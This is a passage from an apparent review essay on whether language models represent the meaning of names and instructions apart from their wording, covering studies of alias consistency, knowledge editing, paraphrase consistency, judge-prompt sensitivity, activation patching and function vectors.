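Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested language models on thousands of real names. They collected alternative names from Wikipedia redirects, such as the one that sends readers who look up "NYT" to the article on The New York Times. Their dataset has 14,672 facts. The questions about each fact have the same correct answer but use different names for the person or thing they are about.

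All 13 models tested sometimes gave a right answer under one name and a wrong one under another. Pythia-12B, an older model, gave "DJ" as the occupation of David Guetta but "actor" for Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms. Sometimes the less standard name produced the better answer. The same model answered "baseball" when asked which sport José García Castro plays, but correctly answered "soccer" for Pepillo II, another name for the same man.

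Small spelling changes disrupted answers the least. For example, dropping the full stops from "J. M. Coetzee" did not change the answer about his birthplace. Aliases and abbreviations, especially initials, disrupted answers the most. Misspellings and other common errors generally fell in between.

In a preliminary test on Pythia-12B, 23.7% of the pairs had one right and one wrong answer. This figure understates the inconsistency, because the model got many questions wrong under both names, and those pairs count as consistent. The model was right under the standard name in 7,106 pairs, and in 2,821 of those, or about 40%, it was wrong under the other name.

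A person who didn't know that Jack Back is David Guetta would fail in the same way, so this result alone doesn't establish the string pattern. The researchers tested Pythia-12B on identities with questions such as whether "NYT" is an initialism for The New York Times. It recognised only 33.4% of the true pairs. The average of this figure and its accuracy on false pairs was 52.2%, barely above chance. Many of the lost facts may therefore be cases of unknown identity, which fit the third pattern. A base model of that age may also be bad at yes-or-no questions, so this test may understate how many identities it has learned.

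For models with public training data, Nishida and colleagues also counted how often each name occurred and how often the person or thing occurred under any name. The two counts tend to rise together, so they measured each count's correlation with accuracy while holding the other constant. For alternative names in Pythia-12B, the correlation was 0.146 for total mentions and 0.064 for mentions under the name in the question. For standard names, the correlations were 0.148 and -0.009.

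Mentions of a thing under its other names seem to help, which they shouldn't if each name had its own separate store of facts. This counts against a pure string pattern. But the correlations are small, and many alternative names share words with the standard one. Something learned about "Cristiano Ronaldo" could carry over to "Christian Ronaldo" through the surname, without any shared record of the man.

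The effect of the name may also depend on how much the model relies on it to recall a fact. In *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), the models had to recall facts through the surrounding text instead of through a person's name. Replacing English names with Arabic, Japanese, Korean or Chinese ones then changed accuracy by only about one percentage point.

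### Changing a fact under one name

Knowledge editing tests more directly whether two names share a record. Researchers edit a model so that it gives a new answer about one fact, then ask about the same fact using another name for the same thing. If that answer changes too, the two names probably share at least part of a record.

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced a test of this kind. One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The edited model should then also name Carminowe as a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson, Prince's full name, and still name Tyka Nelson as his sister. *UniEdit* (2025) and *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) also test aliases. *The Anatomy of an Edit* adds questions that use a description instead of a name, such as one asking for the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records.

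"The founder of Paisley Park Records" is a better test than "Prince Roger Nelson" because it doesn't contain the word "Prince". An edit tied to that word could carry over to the full name even in a model that follows strings. But a model could fail on the description simply because it doesn't know who founded the label, so researchers would have to check that it does before making the edit.

*Editing Large Language Models* (2023) takes its aliases from the database Wikidata and, where Wikidata has none, from synonyms GPT-4 generated. An average over these aliases would be hard to interpret because it would combine names that share words with names that don't, and identities the model knows with ones it doesn't. An evaluation should also check that unrelated facts haven't changed, because an edit that made the model answer "Nicholas Carminowe" to every question about siblings would pass any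 alias test.

### Separating sense from frequency and tokens

A model might do worse on "Jack Back" than on "David Guetta" because it hasn't learned that both names refer to the same man, because "Jack Back" appeared less often in its training data, or because that name's tokens are harder to combine. Rare or misspelled names often consist of more tokens, which the model has to combine before it can retrieve information about what the name refers to. Nishida and colleagues measured frequency but did not examine tokens.

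Researchers could separate these causes by fine-tuning a model on text about invented people. Each person would have two names with the same number of tokens, and the text would use both equally often but state each fact under only one of them. For half of the people, chosen at random, the text would also say that the two names belong to the same person, with the names in both orders because of the reversal curse. For the other half, it would instead include filler of the same length that mentions both names without linking them.

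Let $G$ be the model's accuracy when a question uses the name from the training text minus its accuracy when the question uses the other name. The effect of learning the identity is then

$$S = G_{\text{unlinked}} - G_{\text{linked}}$$

$S$ would be near zero for a model that follows strings, because $G$ would be large for both groups, but large for a model that uses the identity, because $G$ would be large only for the unlinked names. Any remaining differences in frequency or tokens should affect both groups about equally and mostly cancel. To measure those effects, the researchers could make one name longer or rarer among the linked pairs, where a difference in sense shouldn't matter to a plain question.

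A large $S$ still wouldn't show whether a model represents the names' senses or merges the two names completely once it learns that they refer to the same thing. To tell these apart, the researchers would need belief reports about two characters, one who knows that the names belong to the same person and one who doesn't. The model should swap the names in reports about the first character but not the second. Without the first character, a model could pass by refusing every swap after the word "believes".

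The researchers should also run a version that states the facts and the identity in the prompt. If a model passes that version but fails the other, it can treat two names as names of one thing but can't reliably retrieve the identity from its training.

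## Whether different wordings of one request are represented alike

A model might answer "clé" both to the original box instruction and to "Transfer the contents of Box A to Box B and name them in French" because it computes a common state that represents their shared meaning regardless of wording. It might also reach the same answer through two unrelated computations.

"Move the key" and "transfer the contents" are equivalent here only because the key is all that Box A holds. If the box also held a coin, "transfer the contents" would move the coin too. A model therefore has to use the opening description as well as the wording to recognise them as one request, whereas the words alone might be enough for "big" and "large".

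### Checking a model against its own paraphrases

Suppose a researcher writes two versions of a question and a model answers them differently. The model's grasp of the question may depend on the wording. But it may also just not take the two versions to mean the same, like a person who doesn't know that Jack Back is David Guetta. Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, removed this excuse by having the model write the second version itself. They call their measure multisense consistency, and it takes four steps:

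1. The model answers $n$ questions, giving the answers $r_1, \dots, r_n$.
2. The researchers ask the same model to paraphrase or translate each question without changing its meaning.
3. In new runs, the model answers its own versions, giving $r_1^*, \dots, r_n^*$.
4. A function $f$ compares each pair of answers, for example by returning 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't.

The score is the average over all questions:

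$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(r_i, r_i^*)$$

The score does not depend on whether the answers are true. In one illustration, a model names Marrakesh instead of Rabat when asked in English and "Marrakesch" when asked in German, so its answers are consistent even though both are wrong.

Ohmer and colleagues tested a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 in five languages, using simple facts and four standard benchmarks. The model often contradicted itself when a question was paraphrased or translated, even on the simple facts. Bad translations could have caused some contradictions by changing the meaning, so the researchers checked for this in follow-up analyses. They concluded that the model's understanding of a task depended on how the task was presented. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so these results are weak evidence about current models, but the method works on any model.

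Even when a model translates a question itself, there is still some excuse for it answering the two versions differently. A person who translates a question and then answers both versions remembers that they are the same question, but the model writes its translation in one run and answers it in another, with no record of having written it. Researchers could leave the translation in the prompt, but then the model could copy its first answer.

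A high consistency score wouldn't show that the model has a common state either. A model would be perfectly consistent if it answered "yes" to every question, or if it stored each fact once in English and once in German and the two records agreed.

In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest why models remain inconsistent. Standard training scores each answer separately, so nothing directly penalises a model for giving different answers to two wordings of one question. They propose adding a term that compares answers:

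$$\max_\theta \Big[\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2)\big]\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\mathcal{L}$ for the usual training objective. The model gives the answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the wordings $x_1$ and $x_2$, and $\phi$ is 0 if the answers agree and −1 if they don't. The number $\lambda$ sets how much agreement counts. The formula needs the usual objective because without it, a model that always says "yes" would get the highest possible score.

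Such training would also give defenders of the function theory of content a clearer reason to say that a state common to several wordings has the function of carrying what those wordings share. Ordinary training favours such a state only if it happens to improve individual answers, but the added term would reward the model for treating the wordings alike.

### Similar answers and changed verdicts

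Recent studies seem to disagree about how much wording matters. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 requests with no single right answer and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They turned each answer into a vector with a separate model and measured how similar the vectors were. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8, whereas answers paired at random scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

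Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. Paraphrases of the same request also led to answers with identical phrases.

In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) found far more sensitivity to wording in models that grade other models' output, a common way to evaluate chatbots. For each grading task, they used an original prompt and four paraphrases, with the temperature near zero to limit randomness. One prompt asked whether a response was "understandable", and a paraphrase asked whether it was "clear and easy to comprehend".

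The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance. If $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

| Who graded, and how the wording varied | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Models, identical prompt five times | 0.89 |
| People, different wordings | 0.80 |
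| Models, different wordings: does the evidence support the answer? | 0.69 |
| Models, different wordings: is the answer correct? | 0.47 |
| Models, different wordings: is the response interesting? | 0.39 |
| Models, different wordings: is the response understandable? | 0.31 |
| Models, different wordings: how good is an open-ended response, from 1 to 10? | 0.28 |

The average over all tasks and five models was 0.40. Subasic and colleagues give 0.24 in their summary, possibly because that figure also counts disagreement between models. Either way, the models' answers were much less consistent when the wording changed.

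The comparison with people is less certain. The researchers say they rescaled the human figures to run from 0 to 1, but kappa can be negative, so the human and model figures may not be on the same scale. Some of the paraphrases may also have changed the task slightly. For example, a response can be understandable without being easy to comprehend, so a careful grader might answer "yes" to one prompt and "no" to the other. Human raters scored pairs of prompts on whether they asked for the same task, and the average was 76 out of 100, which is high but leaves room for such differences.

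Kappa can also exaggerate instability when the correct verdict is the same for nearly every item. Suppose two wordings each produce "yes" for 95 of 100 responses but "no" for a different five. They agree on 90 responses, but chance alone would produce agreement on 90.5 on average, so kappa is slightly below zero.

Even after these allowances, the changed verdicts are compatible with the similar answers to open requests. Let $m$ be a model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", and let $\delta$ be the change that a new wording makes to this difference. At a temperature near zero, the verdict changes only if $m$ and $m + \delta$ have opposite signs. Suppose "yes" and "no" are the only options and $\delta = -0.2$. If $m = 0.1$, the probability of "yes" falls from about 52% to 48%, and the verdict flips. If $m = 3$, the probability falls from 95% to 94%, and the verdict stays the same.

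A small shift of this kind would hardly be noticeable in answers to an open request. It might make weaver metaphors slightly more likely and river metaphors slightly less, but most would still be about rivers. The similarity measure can also count two differently worded answers about rivers as nearly alike, whereas it counts "yes" and "no" as complete disagreement.

This explanation fits the pattern in the table, where models were most stable on the tasks with the most concrete criteria. Recording the probabilities of "yes" and "no" under each wording would test it. If most changed verdicts came from cases where the two were nearly equal, rewording would have had only a small effect on the model.

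Similar answers are also weak evidence that a model represents two requests alike. If a model mentions rivers whenever a prompt contains "metaphor" and "time", its answers will be similar however the user words the rest of the request. A better test would also include "Write about time without using a metaphor", which contains the same key words but is a different request.

### Directions that change with meaning but not with wording

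In *Invariant Features in Language Models*, Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026) looked directly for a common state. They built 1,400 groups of sentences and ran them through nine models with 4 to 16 billion parameters. Each group has one original sentence, 20 paraphrases and 20 sentences with a different meaning. For "What is the official language of France?", one paraphrase is "Which language holds official status in France?" A sentence with a mild change in meaning is about the national currency of France, and one with a larger change is about the longest river in South America.

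The researchers took the activation at the last token of each sentence and subtracted the activation for the original. Let $\Delta_i$ be the difference for sentence $i$. They then summarised how these differences spread out, separately for the $n$ paraphrases and the $m$ changed sentences:

$$S_{\text{same}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Delta_i \Delta_i^\top, \qquad S_{\text{changed}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \Delta_j \Delta_j^\top$$

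For any direction $v$ in the space of activations, the ratio

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{v^\top S_{\text{changed}}\, v}{v^\top S_{\text{same}}\, v}$$

is large if changing the meaning moves the activation along $v$ much more than rewording does. The researchers kept the directions with the largest ratios, which they call invariant. They found these directions with half of the sentences in each group and tested them on the other half.

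The test was a form of activation patching. The researchers replaced only the part of an activation that lay along the invariant directions, or only the rest of it, with the same part from another sentence. They then measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed, using the KL divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes:

| Part replaced | From a paraphrase | From a changed sentence in the same group | From another group |
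|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant directions | 0.03–0.05 | 0.34–0.43 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Everything else | 0.12–0.15 | 0.11–0.14 | 0.01–0.11 |

The ranges cover the nine models. For the invariant directions, the contrast between paraphrases and changed sentences was clearest in the middle and later layers. This contrast hardly depended on whether the researchers kept 1, 10 or 32 directions.

Paraphrasing has little effect on the invariant directions partly because the researchers selected directions along which paraphrases hardly differ. Swapping the part of the representation along those directions between paraphrases therefore replaces it with almost the same thing. Because the test used new paraphrases, the result shows that the directions weren't peculiar to the sentences used to find them, but it doesn't show that they carry the meaning of the question.

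Shared vocabulary or a shared answer would also produce these results. Both wordings about France contain "official", "language" and "France", whereas the question about currency lacks "language" and the one about rivers lacks all three words. Both wordings also lead to "French", while the changed questions lead to "euro" and "Amazon". A direction that represented only the upcoming answer would be stable under rewording and would strongly affect the next token. The researchers could test whether the direction represents more than the answer by adding "What is the official language of Monaco?", a different question with the same answer.

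The rest of the activation also affects the output. Replacing it with the same part from a paraphrase changed the output about three times as much as replacing the invariant part. Dasgupta and colleagues accept that this remainder probably encodes some meaning as well as wording. Oddly, taking it from an unrelated group usually changed the output less than taking it from a paraphrase.

The study finds that around a given sentence, rewording and changing the meaning mostly move the activation in different directions. But each group has its own invariant directions, so the study doesn't identify one part of the activation that holds the meaning of every sentence.

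### Rewording a question about many texts

Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, held the text fixed and changed the question about it. In one experiment, Llama-3-8B read 1,920 short stories that combined eight emotions with eight topics. For each story, the researchers recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt, once with the question "What topic is this text about?" and once with "What emotion does this text express?"

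They then looked for a single mathematical rule that turns the activations for the topic question into those for the emotion question. The simplest rule adds the same vector to the activation for every story. More flexible rules also rotate, stretch or bend the activations, or mix their dimensions. Across models and tasks, adding one vector accounted for the largest share of the change, and the other operations contributed more in the middle and later layers.

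To test rewording, the researchers wrote three paraphrases of the emotion question. They fitted a rule $\hat{f}_i$ that led from the topic question to paraphrase $i$, and then checked how well it predicted the activations for the original emotion question on new stories. If $X^A$ and $X^B$ contain the activations for the topic question and the original emotion question, the score is

$$R_i^2 = 1 - \frac{\lVert X^B - \hat{f}_i(X^A)\rVert^2}{\lVert X^B - X^A\rVert^2}$$

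A score of 1 means the rule predicts perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than leaving the activations unchanged. If the wording made no difference, a rule fitted on a paraphrase would do as well as one fitted on the original question.

In Llama-3-8B, different wordings of one request were represented nearly alike in all but the earliest layers. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a model that also processes images, the scores for a reworded question about artistic style approached those for the original mainly in the deeper layers. The representations of different wordings therefore seem to converge as processing continues, though at different depths in these two experiments.

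The researchers tested some of their rules by patching, but with the original questions, not the paraphrases. The convergence is therefore evidence about the activations, but not about how the model uses them. If every paraphrase of the emotion question contained "emotion", that shared word could also explain part of the convergence.

Closeness between two activations doesn't show that they have the same content. The researchers also compared six kinds of change between questions, and going from "Does this text express joy?" to "Does this text express sadness?" moved the activations least, even though the right answer for a happy story changes from "yes" to "no". The activations may be so close because the questions share almost all their words and call for the same kind of answer. A small difference can still decide the answer if later layers are sensitive to it.

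### One sum in symbols, words and code

Paraphrases in one language usually share some words, but versions of a sum written in symbols, as a story and as Python code share little except the numbers. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether three Llama-3 models, with one to eight billion parameters, use the same neurons for all three versions. A neuron here is a single unit in the part of each layer that processes each token position separately.

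In all three formats, probes could first read the answer more than half of the time at the same layer, which was layer 19 in the eight-billion-parameter model. For each format, the researchers ranked neurons from layer 16 onwards by how much they affected the answer. The three rankings overlapped most among the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer. Lower-ranked neurons were more specific to one format.

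Removing the shared neurons quickly destroyed the model's ability to answer correctly, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. The researchers also tried keeping the shared neurons and replacing the activity of all other neurons in the late layers with averages. Keeping about 100 to 500 neurons per layer was enough to restore addition and subtraction almost fully. Attention and the earlier layers were still working normally, so this doesn't mean those neurons could do arithmetic alone.

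The models' accuracy varied by format. The largest one solved 96.9% of multiplications in code, 75.4% in symbols and 65.3% in word problems. Naganna and colleagues therefore looked for pairs of numbers that a model handled correctly in one format but not in another. They copied the shared neurons' activations at the last token from the successful run into the failed one. Copying from code or word problems into symbols corrected more than 97% of the mistakes in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% of those in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

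A model can give inconsistent answers to two versions of a problem and still use largely the same neurons for both. A low multisense consistency score therefore doesn't show that a model lacks shared internal states for different wordings. The mistake might arise earlier, while the model works out which numbers and operation the text describes.

It's less clear what the copied activations represent. In the successful run, the model has often computed the answer by the late layers at the last token, and copying that answer would correct the mistake even if the model had reached it differently in each format. The researchers describe a control that copies activations from a problem with different numbers, but they discuss results only for matching problems and random neurons. A useful control would copy from a different sum with the same answer, such as 20 + 17 for 12 + 25. If this corrected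 just as many mistakes, the neurons would probably be representing the answer, 37.

The researchers also classified the patterns that each shared neuron responds to, such as answers within a certain range or with certain digits. On average, only 30.6% of the neurons had exactly the same classification in symbols, words and code, although the classifications overlapped far more than chance would predict. Many of these neurons therefore seem to respond to related but not identical patterns in the three formats.

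### Why the test needs a negation

A state that represents the meaning of a request must stay the same when only the wording changes, and change when the meaning does. Comparing paraphrases can't test both requirements, because a state that was the same for every input would match perfectly across paraphrases, and one that recorded only the key words would match across most of them. The most informative comparison is therefore with a sentence that looks like the original but asks for something else, such as a negation.

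In the box example, a researcher could replace "it" with "Box B" in the original instruction, to avoid a dispute about the pronoun, and compare it with three others. Each kind of state would group them differently:

| Instruction | Correct answer | Close to the original if the state follows the words? | If it follows the answer? | If it follows the request? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Transfer the contents of Box A to Box B and name them in French." | clé | no | yes | yes |
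| "Don't move the key from Box A to Box B, but give the French word for what is in Box B." | rien | yes | no | no |
| "Give the French word for 'key'." | clé | no | yes | no |

Only a state that represents what is being requested would group the original with the "transfer" version and with neither of the others. The researcher would need many such sets, varied so that a probe couldn't succeed by detecting the word "don't". Some sets should use other near-paraphrases, such as a sentence with "from" and "to" swapped. In some, the negated sentence should be the one that matches the original, as "Don't leave the key in Box A" roughly matches "Take the key out of Box A".

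Patching would then show whether the model uses the difference. Copying a state from the "transfer" run should leave the answer as "clé", while copying one from the "don't move" run should change it to "rien". As with the key's location, patching earlier and asking other questions, such as whether Box A is empty, would help check whether the state carries more than the word "rien".

Translation allows an even stricter test. The researcher could write the original instruction and its negation in both English and German. The two English sentences share almost all their words, while the English original shares little with its German translation except the box labels and the language requested for the answer. Activations that grouped by language would reflect the wording. Shared vocabulary could hardly explain the result if the two originals grouped together and the two negations did too. The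 researcher could then patch the state from the German negation into the English original and see whether the answer changed from "clé" to "rien".

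## What a model holds of an instruction and how it uses it

A model could answer "clé" to the box instruction because it represents what the user is asking for. Or it could be treating phrases like "give the French word for" as a cue to translate whatever noun is nearby, because such phrases usually come before a translation in its training text. Changing the instruction's ending to "then say whether 'clé' is the French word for what is in it" separates these explanations. The right answer becomes "yes", but a model that relies on the cue will probably still answer "clé".

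Researchers have made similar comparisons with whole tasks, by giving models instructions that ask for the wrong thing.

### Misleading and irrelevant instructions

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested models on deciding whether one text follows from another. They wrote more than 30 templates for presenting the two texts. Some gave a proper instruction, such as asking whether we should assume the second text is true. Misleading templates asked for something else, such as whether the first text was sports news. Irrelevant templates inserted a remark about boiling bonito flakes, and others added nothing. A model that used the instruction's content should have done best when the instruction described the task.

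In most of the experiments, the models also received up to 256 labelled examples, and they did as well with irrelevant templates as with proper instructions. Every model did better with proper instructions than with at least one kind of misleading template, but the kind varied by model. The models generally did much worse with templates that had no added text.

The examples weaken this evidence because they show what the task is regardless of the instruction. Without examples, most of the models scored barely above chance. The exception was T0, which its developers had tuned on hundreds of prompts. A version with three billion parameters did about equally well with proper and misleading instructions. T0++, a larger version tuned on more datasets, responded differently depending on the kind of template, but it still did the original task fairly well when the template described a different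 one.

Webson and Pavlick assumed that people would do badly with irrelevant and misleading instructions. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) checked this in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* by giving each participant a single test item before any others. For the misleading instructions, they chose pairs of texts where obeying the instruction gave the opposite answer from judging whether the second text follows from the first. In one pair, the first text says that a male rabbit is called a buck and a female rabbit a doe, and the second is "A female rabbit is called a buck". The instruction is to judge whether the two share lots of similar words. They do, so the answer is yes, but the second text doesn't follow from the first.

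The table gives the share of answers that were correct for the original task under two of the instructions:

| Instruction | People | T0++ | Flan-T5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading: do the texts have the same meaning? | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Irrelevant: a remark about Middle English | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

After an irrelevant remark, people defaulted to judging whether the second text follows, just as the models did. Doing well with irrelevant templates therefore doesn't show that a model fails to understand instructions. The misleading instructions are a better test. People mostly followed these, while T0++, Flan-T5 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 tended to keep judging whether the second text follows. GPT-4 came closer to people overall, but it varied a lot between instructions and ignored the one in the table. Each model's score for a misleading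 instruction is based on only five items.

Practice during tuning can't fully explain why the models favor this task, because T0++'s tuning did not include it. Both models and people may simply associate two texts followed by a yes-or-no question with this task.

### Answers that follow a sentence's grammar

The 2023 version of GPT-4 is out of date, and more recent work has examined a less obvious cue, the grammar of the instruction. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) reports that a model can correctly answer "France" to "Where is Paris located?" and still answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsensical question with a similar sequence of parts of speech.

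To study this under controlled conditions, they fine-tuned OLMo-2 models, an open family, on 21,606 examples of facts such as which country a place is in or which genre a work belongs to. Each kind of fact had its own sequence of parts of speech. They then tested the models on sentences with some words replaced by synonyms, antonyms or random words of the same parts of speech, and on paraphrases with different grammar. They also used the sentence pattern for one kind of fact to ask about another. In each cell below, the first number is accuracy with the fact's own pattern and the second is accuracy with the other pattern:

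| Test sentence | 1B model | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words as in training | 0.93 / 0.42 | 0.92 / 0.51 | 0.94 / 0.40 |
| Synonyms, same grammar | 0.91 / 0.40 | 0.91 / 0.43 | 0.93 / 0.42 |
| Antonyms, same grammar | 0.90 / 0.41 | 0.90 / 0.49 | 0.93 / 0.56 |
| Random words, same grammar | 0.24 / 0.25 | 0.22 / 0.27 | 0.13 / 0.24 |
| Paraphrase, different grammar | 0.53 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.63 | 0.84 / 0.50 |

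With a fact's own pattern, antonyms worked as well as synonyms and better than a paraphrase that kept the meaning. The models were therefore not relying on the sentence's meaning. Grammar alone wasn't enough either, because random words with the same grammar reduced accuracy to 0.24 or less. The models may have relied on both grammar and the remaining familiar words.

The training sentences also gave the models little meaning to use. Shaib and colleagues deliberately worded the sentences neutrally, writing, for example, that a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country. That wording doesn't indicate that the missing word is a country rather than, say, a composer. The experiment shows that models can learn to rely on a sentence's form when its meaning doesn't help, but not that they prefer form when meaning would be enough.

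Shaib and colleagues then tested existing models on tasks from a public collection of instructions. One task was to classify the sentiment of short posts. For each item, they counted a template as familiar if the model had answered correctly with the template's exact wording, and as unfamiliar otherwise. When they replaced words in the templates with synonyms, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.85 with familiar templates and 0.48 with unfamiliar ones. GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36, while Llama-4-Maverick scored 0.33 with both.

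This way of sorting templates makes a drop likely whatever the cause, because a model that gets an item right or wrong with one wording will probably do the same with a close synonym. High scores with antonyms and random words would be better evidence of reliance on grammar. But OLMo-2-7B, the only one of these models known to have trained on the data, scored only 0.46 with antonyms and 0.15 with random words on familiar templates, where guessing among three labels would give about 0.33. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o and Llama-4 results speculative, and they tested no models that reason at length before answering.

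When a model ignores an instruction, none of these behavioural tests can show whether it failed to represent what the instruction asks for or represented it and did something else.

### Extracting a task from a model

A function vector is a vector that researchers extract from a model's activations and that makes the model perform a task when they add it to a run that doesn't state the task. Todd and colleagues published the original procedure in 2024. For the task of naming a country's capital, it goes as follows:

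1. The researchers collect prompts with worked examples, such as "Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago, Egypt:", that the model completes correctly. They average the output of each attention head at the last token over these prompts.
2. They shuffle the answers in the examples, so that Japan might go with Santiago and the examples no longer show the task.
3. In a run on a shuffled prompt, they replace one head's output with its average from the first step, and measure how much more likely the right answer becomes.
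4. They select the heads with the largest effects over many tasks, usually 20, and add up those heads' averages for the task of naming capitals.

Let $\bar a_h$ be the average output of head $h$, $\tilde p$ a shuffled prompt, $y$ the right answer and $H$ the set of selected heads. The effect of a head and the function vector $v$ are then

$$\text{effect}(h) = P(y \mid \tilde p,\ a_h := \bar a_h) - P(y \mid \tilde p), \qquad v = \sum_{h \in H} \bar a_h$$

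To test the vector, the researchers give the model "Egypt" without examples or instructions, and add $v$ to the residual stream about a third of the way through the layers. If the model now outputs "Cairo", the vector has supplied the task. It can't have supplied the answer, because it is an average over many countries. Nor can it just have made capital cities more likely in general, because that wouldn't favour Cairo over Lima.

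Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues extended the procedure to instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city" in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025). They replaced the instruction with unrelated text or with an instruction for another task, instead of shuffling answers. When the best models were given no instruction, the resulting vectors raised their accuracy on about 50 simple tasks from below 20% to above 50%.

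They then compared the top 20 heads identified using instructions with the top 20 identified using worked examples. The two sets shared 7 heads in the Llama models with three billion parameters and only 4 in those with eight billion. Even 4 is well above chance, since two random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would share about 0.4 on average. The instruction heads also had smaller effects, which suggests that a model spreads its processing of instructions over more components.

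In another experiment, Davidson and colleagues used one kind of prompt to choose the heads and the other to record their outputs. Accuracy usually fell less when they chose the heads with instructions and recorded the outputs with examples than when they did the reverse. They conclude that instructions rely on heads that play a minor part in learning from examples, and that the heads that matter most for examples are less useful for instructions.

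Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone, as one would expect if they carried different information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit may come from a stronger push towards the task. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure could also miss a representation that both kinds of prompt share.

Models that process both images and text seem to have a shared representation of this kind. In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, Luo, Darrell and Bar (2025) specified six tasks, such as naming a country's capital, through an instruction, text examples or image examples. In a middle layer, the activations at a token near the end of the prompt grouped by task, whether the examples used text or images. Vectors taken from text examples or from instructions also worked when applied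 to image questions.

The two studies seem to disagree, perhaps because they measure different things. Luo and colleagues used the whole activation at one token, which many heads contribute to, while Davidson and colleagues looked for the heads that contribute most. Different heads could write much the same information into the residual stream. The models and tasks also differ, so a fair comparison would apply both methods to the same model.

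### The state at the end of an instruction

A function vector comes from the last token of the whole prompt, where the model has already processed both the instruction and the word it applies to. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) instead study the activations at the last token of the instruction, which they call instruction vectors. These can't depend on a question that comes later in the prompt.

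The experiments used the base, instruction-tuned and preference-trained versions of OLMo-2 models with one and seven billion parameters. The preference-trained版 versions had been trained further, after instruction tuning, on preferences between responses. The main tests were two pairs of tasks in which the correct answer for the same word depends on the task. In one pair, the model gives either an adjective's comparative form or its antonym. In the other, it gives an animal's typical colour or says whether it can fly.

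Suppose the adjective is "cold". The answer should be "colder" if the instruction is "Given an adjective, state its comparative form", and "hot" if it is "Given an adjective, state its antonym". The researchers first run the model on the full prompt and record the activation at the instruction's final full stop. They then run it on "cold" alone, with a meaningless filler token in front, and put the recorded activation at the filler's position. If that activation encodes the request, the model should be more likely to answer "colder" with the activation from the first instruction and "hot" with the one from the second.

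Bigoulaeva and colleagues measured the effect by the right answer's rank among all possible next tokens. If patching moves the answer from rank $r_0$ to rank $r_1$, the gain is

$$g = \frac{1}{r_1} - \frac{1}{r_0}$$

In the one-billion-parameter models, the best average gain from patching a single layer was 0.08 for comparatives and 0.14 for antonyms. For comparison, an answer that moved from 20th place to 5th would gain 0.15. Copying one activation therefore pushes the model towards the task but falls far short of replacing the instruction.

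### Whether two layers do more than their sum

Bigoulaeva and colleagues also patched two layers at once and report that the joint effect exceeded the sum of the separate effects, which they call superadditivity. If so, patching one layer at a time would understate what these activations do. But the average gains that they publish for the one-billion-parameter models support this claim only for some tasks:

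| Task and model | Layers | Gain from first alone | Gain from second alone | Sum | Gain from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative, instruction-tuned | 0 and 3 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.14 | at most 0.05 |
| Antonym, instruction-tuned | 0 and 3 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.27 | at most 0.08 |
| Colour, base | 6 and 7 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Can it fly, base | 4 and 8 | at most 0.05 | at most 0.05 | at most 0.10 | 0.17 |

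("At most" marks combinations that are missing from the published list of the ten largest gains, so their gain can't exceed the smallest on the list.)

For the comparative and the antonym, patching both layers had a smaller effect than patching either one alone. Some overlap is expected because the residual stream at layer 3 already includes what earlier layers added. For the question about flying, however, patching two layers together produced a clear gain, even though patching each one alone did little.

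Even that result may have a simple explanation, because a gain in reciprocal rank isn't proportional to how much a patch raises the answer's score. If each patch alone moves the answer from 20th place to 10th, each gains 0.05, but if the two together move it to 5th, they gain 0.15. The researchers also measured the answer's raw score, which avoids this problem, and by that measure too, some pairs gained less than the sum of their separate gains. On a task about indirect replies, layers 13 and 14 of the instruction-tuned model gave gains of 0.29 and 0.10 alone and 0.31 together.

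Their significance tests don't resolve the question. Each prompt scores 1 if the joint effect is at least as large as the sum and 0 otherwise, so a tie counts as a success. The published values also match a comparison of the average score with 50, when it should be compared with 0.5.

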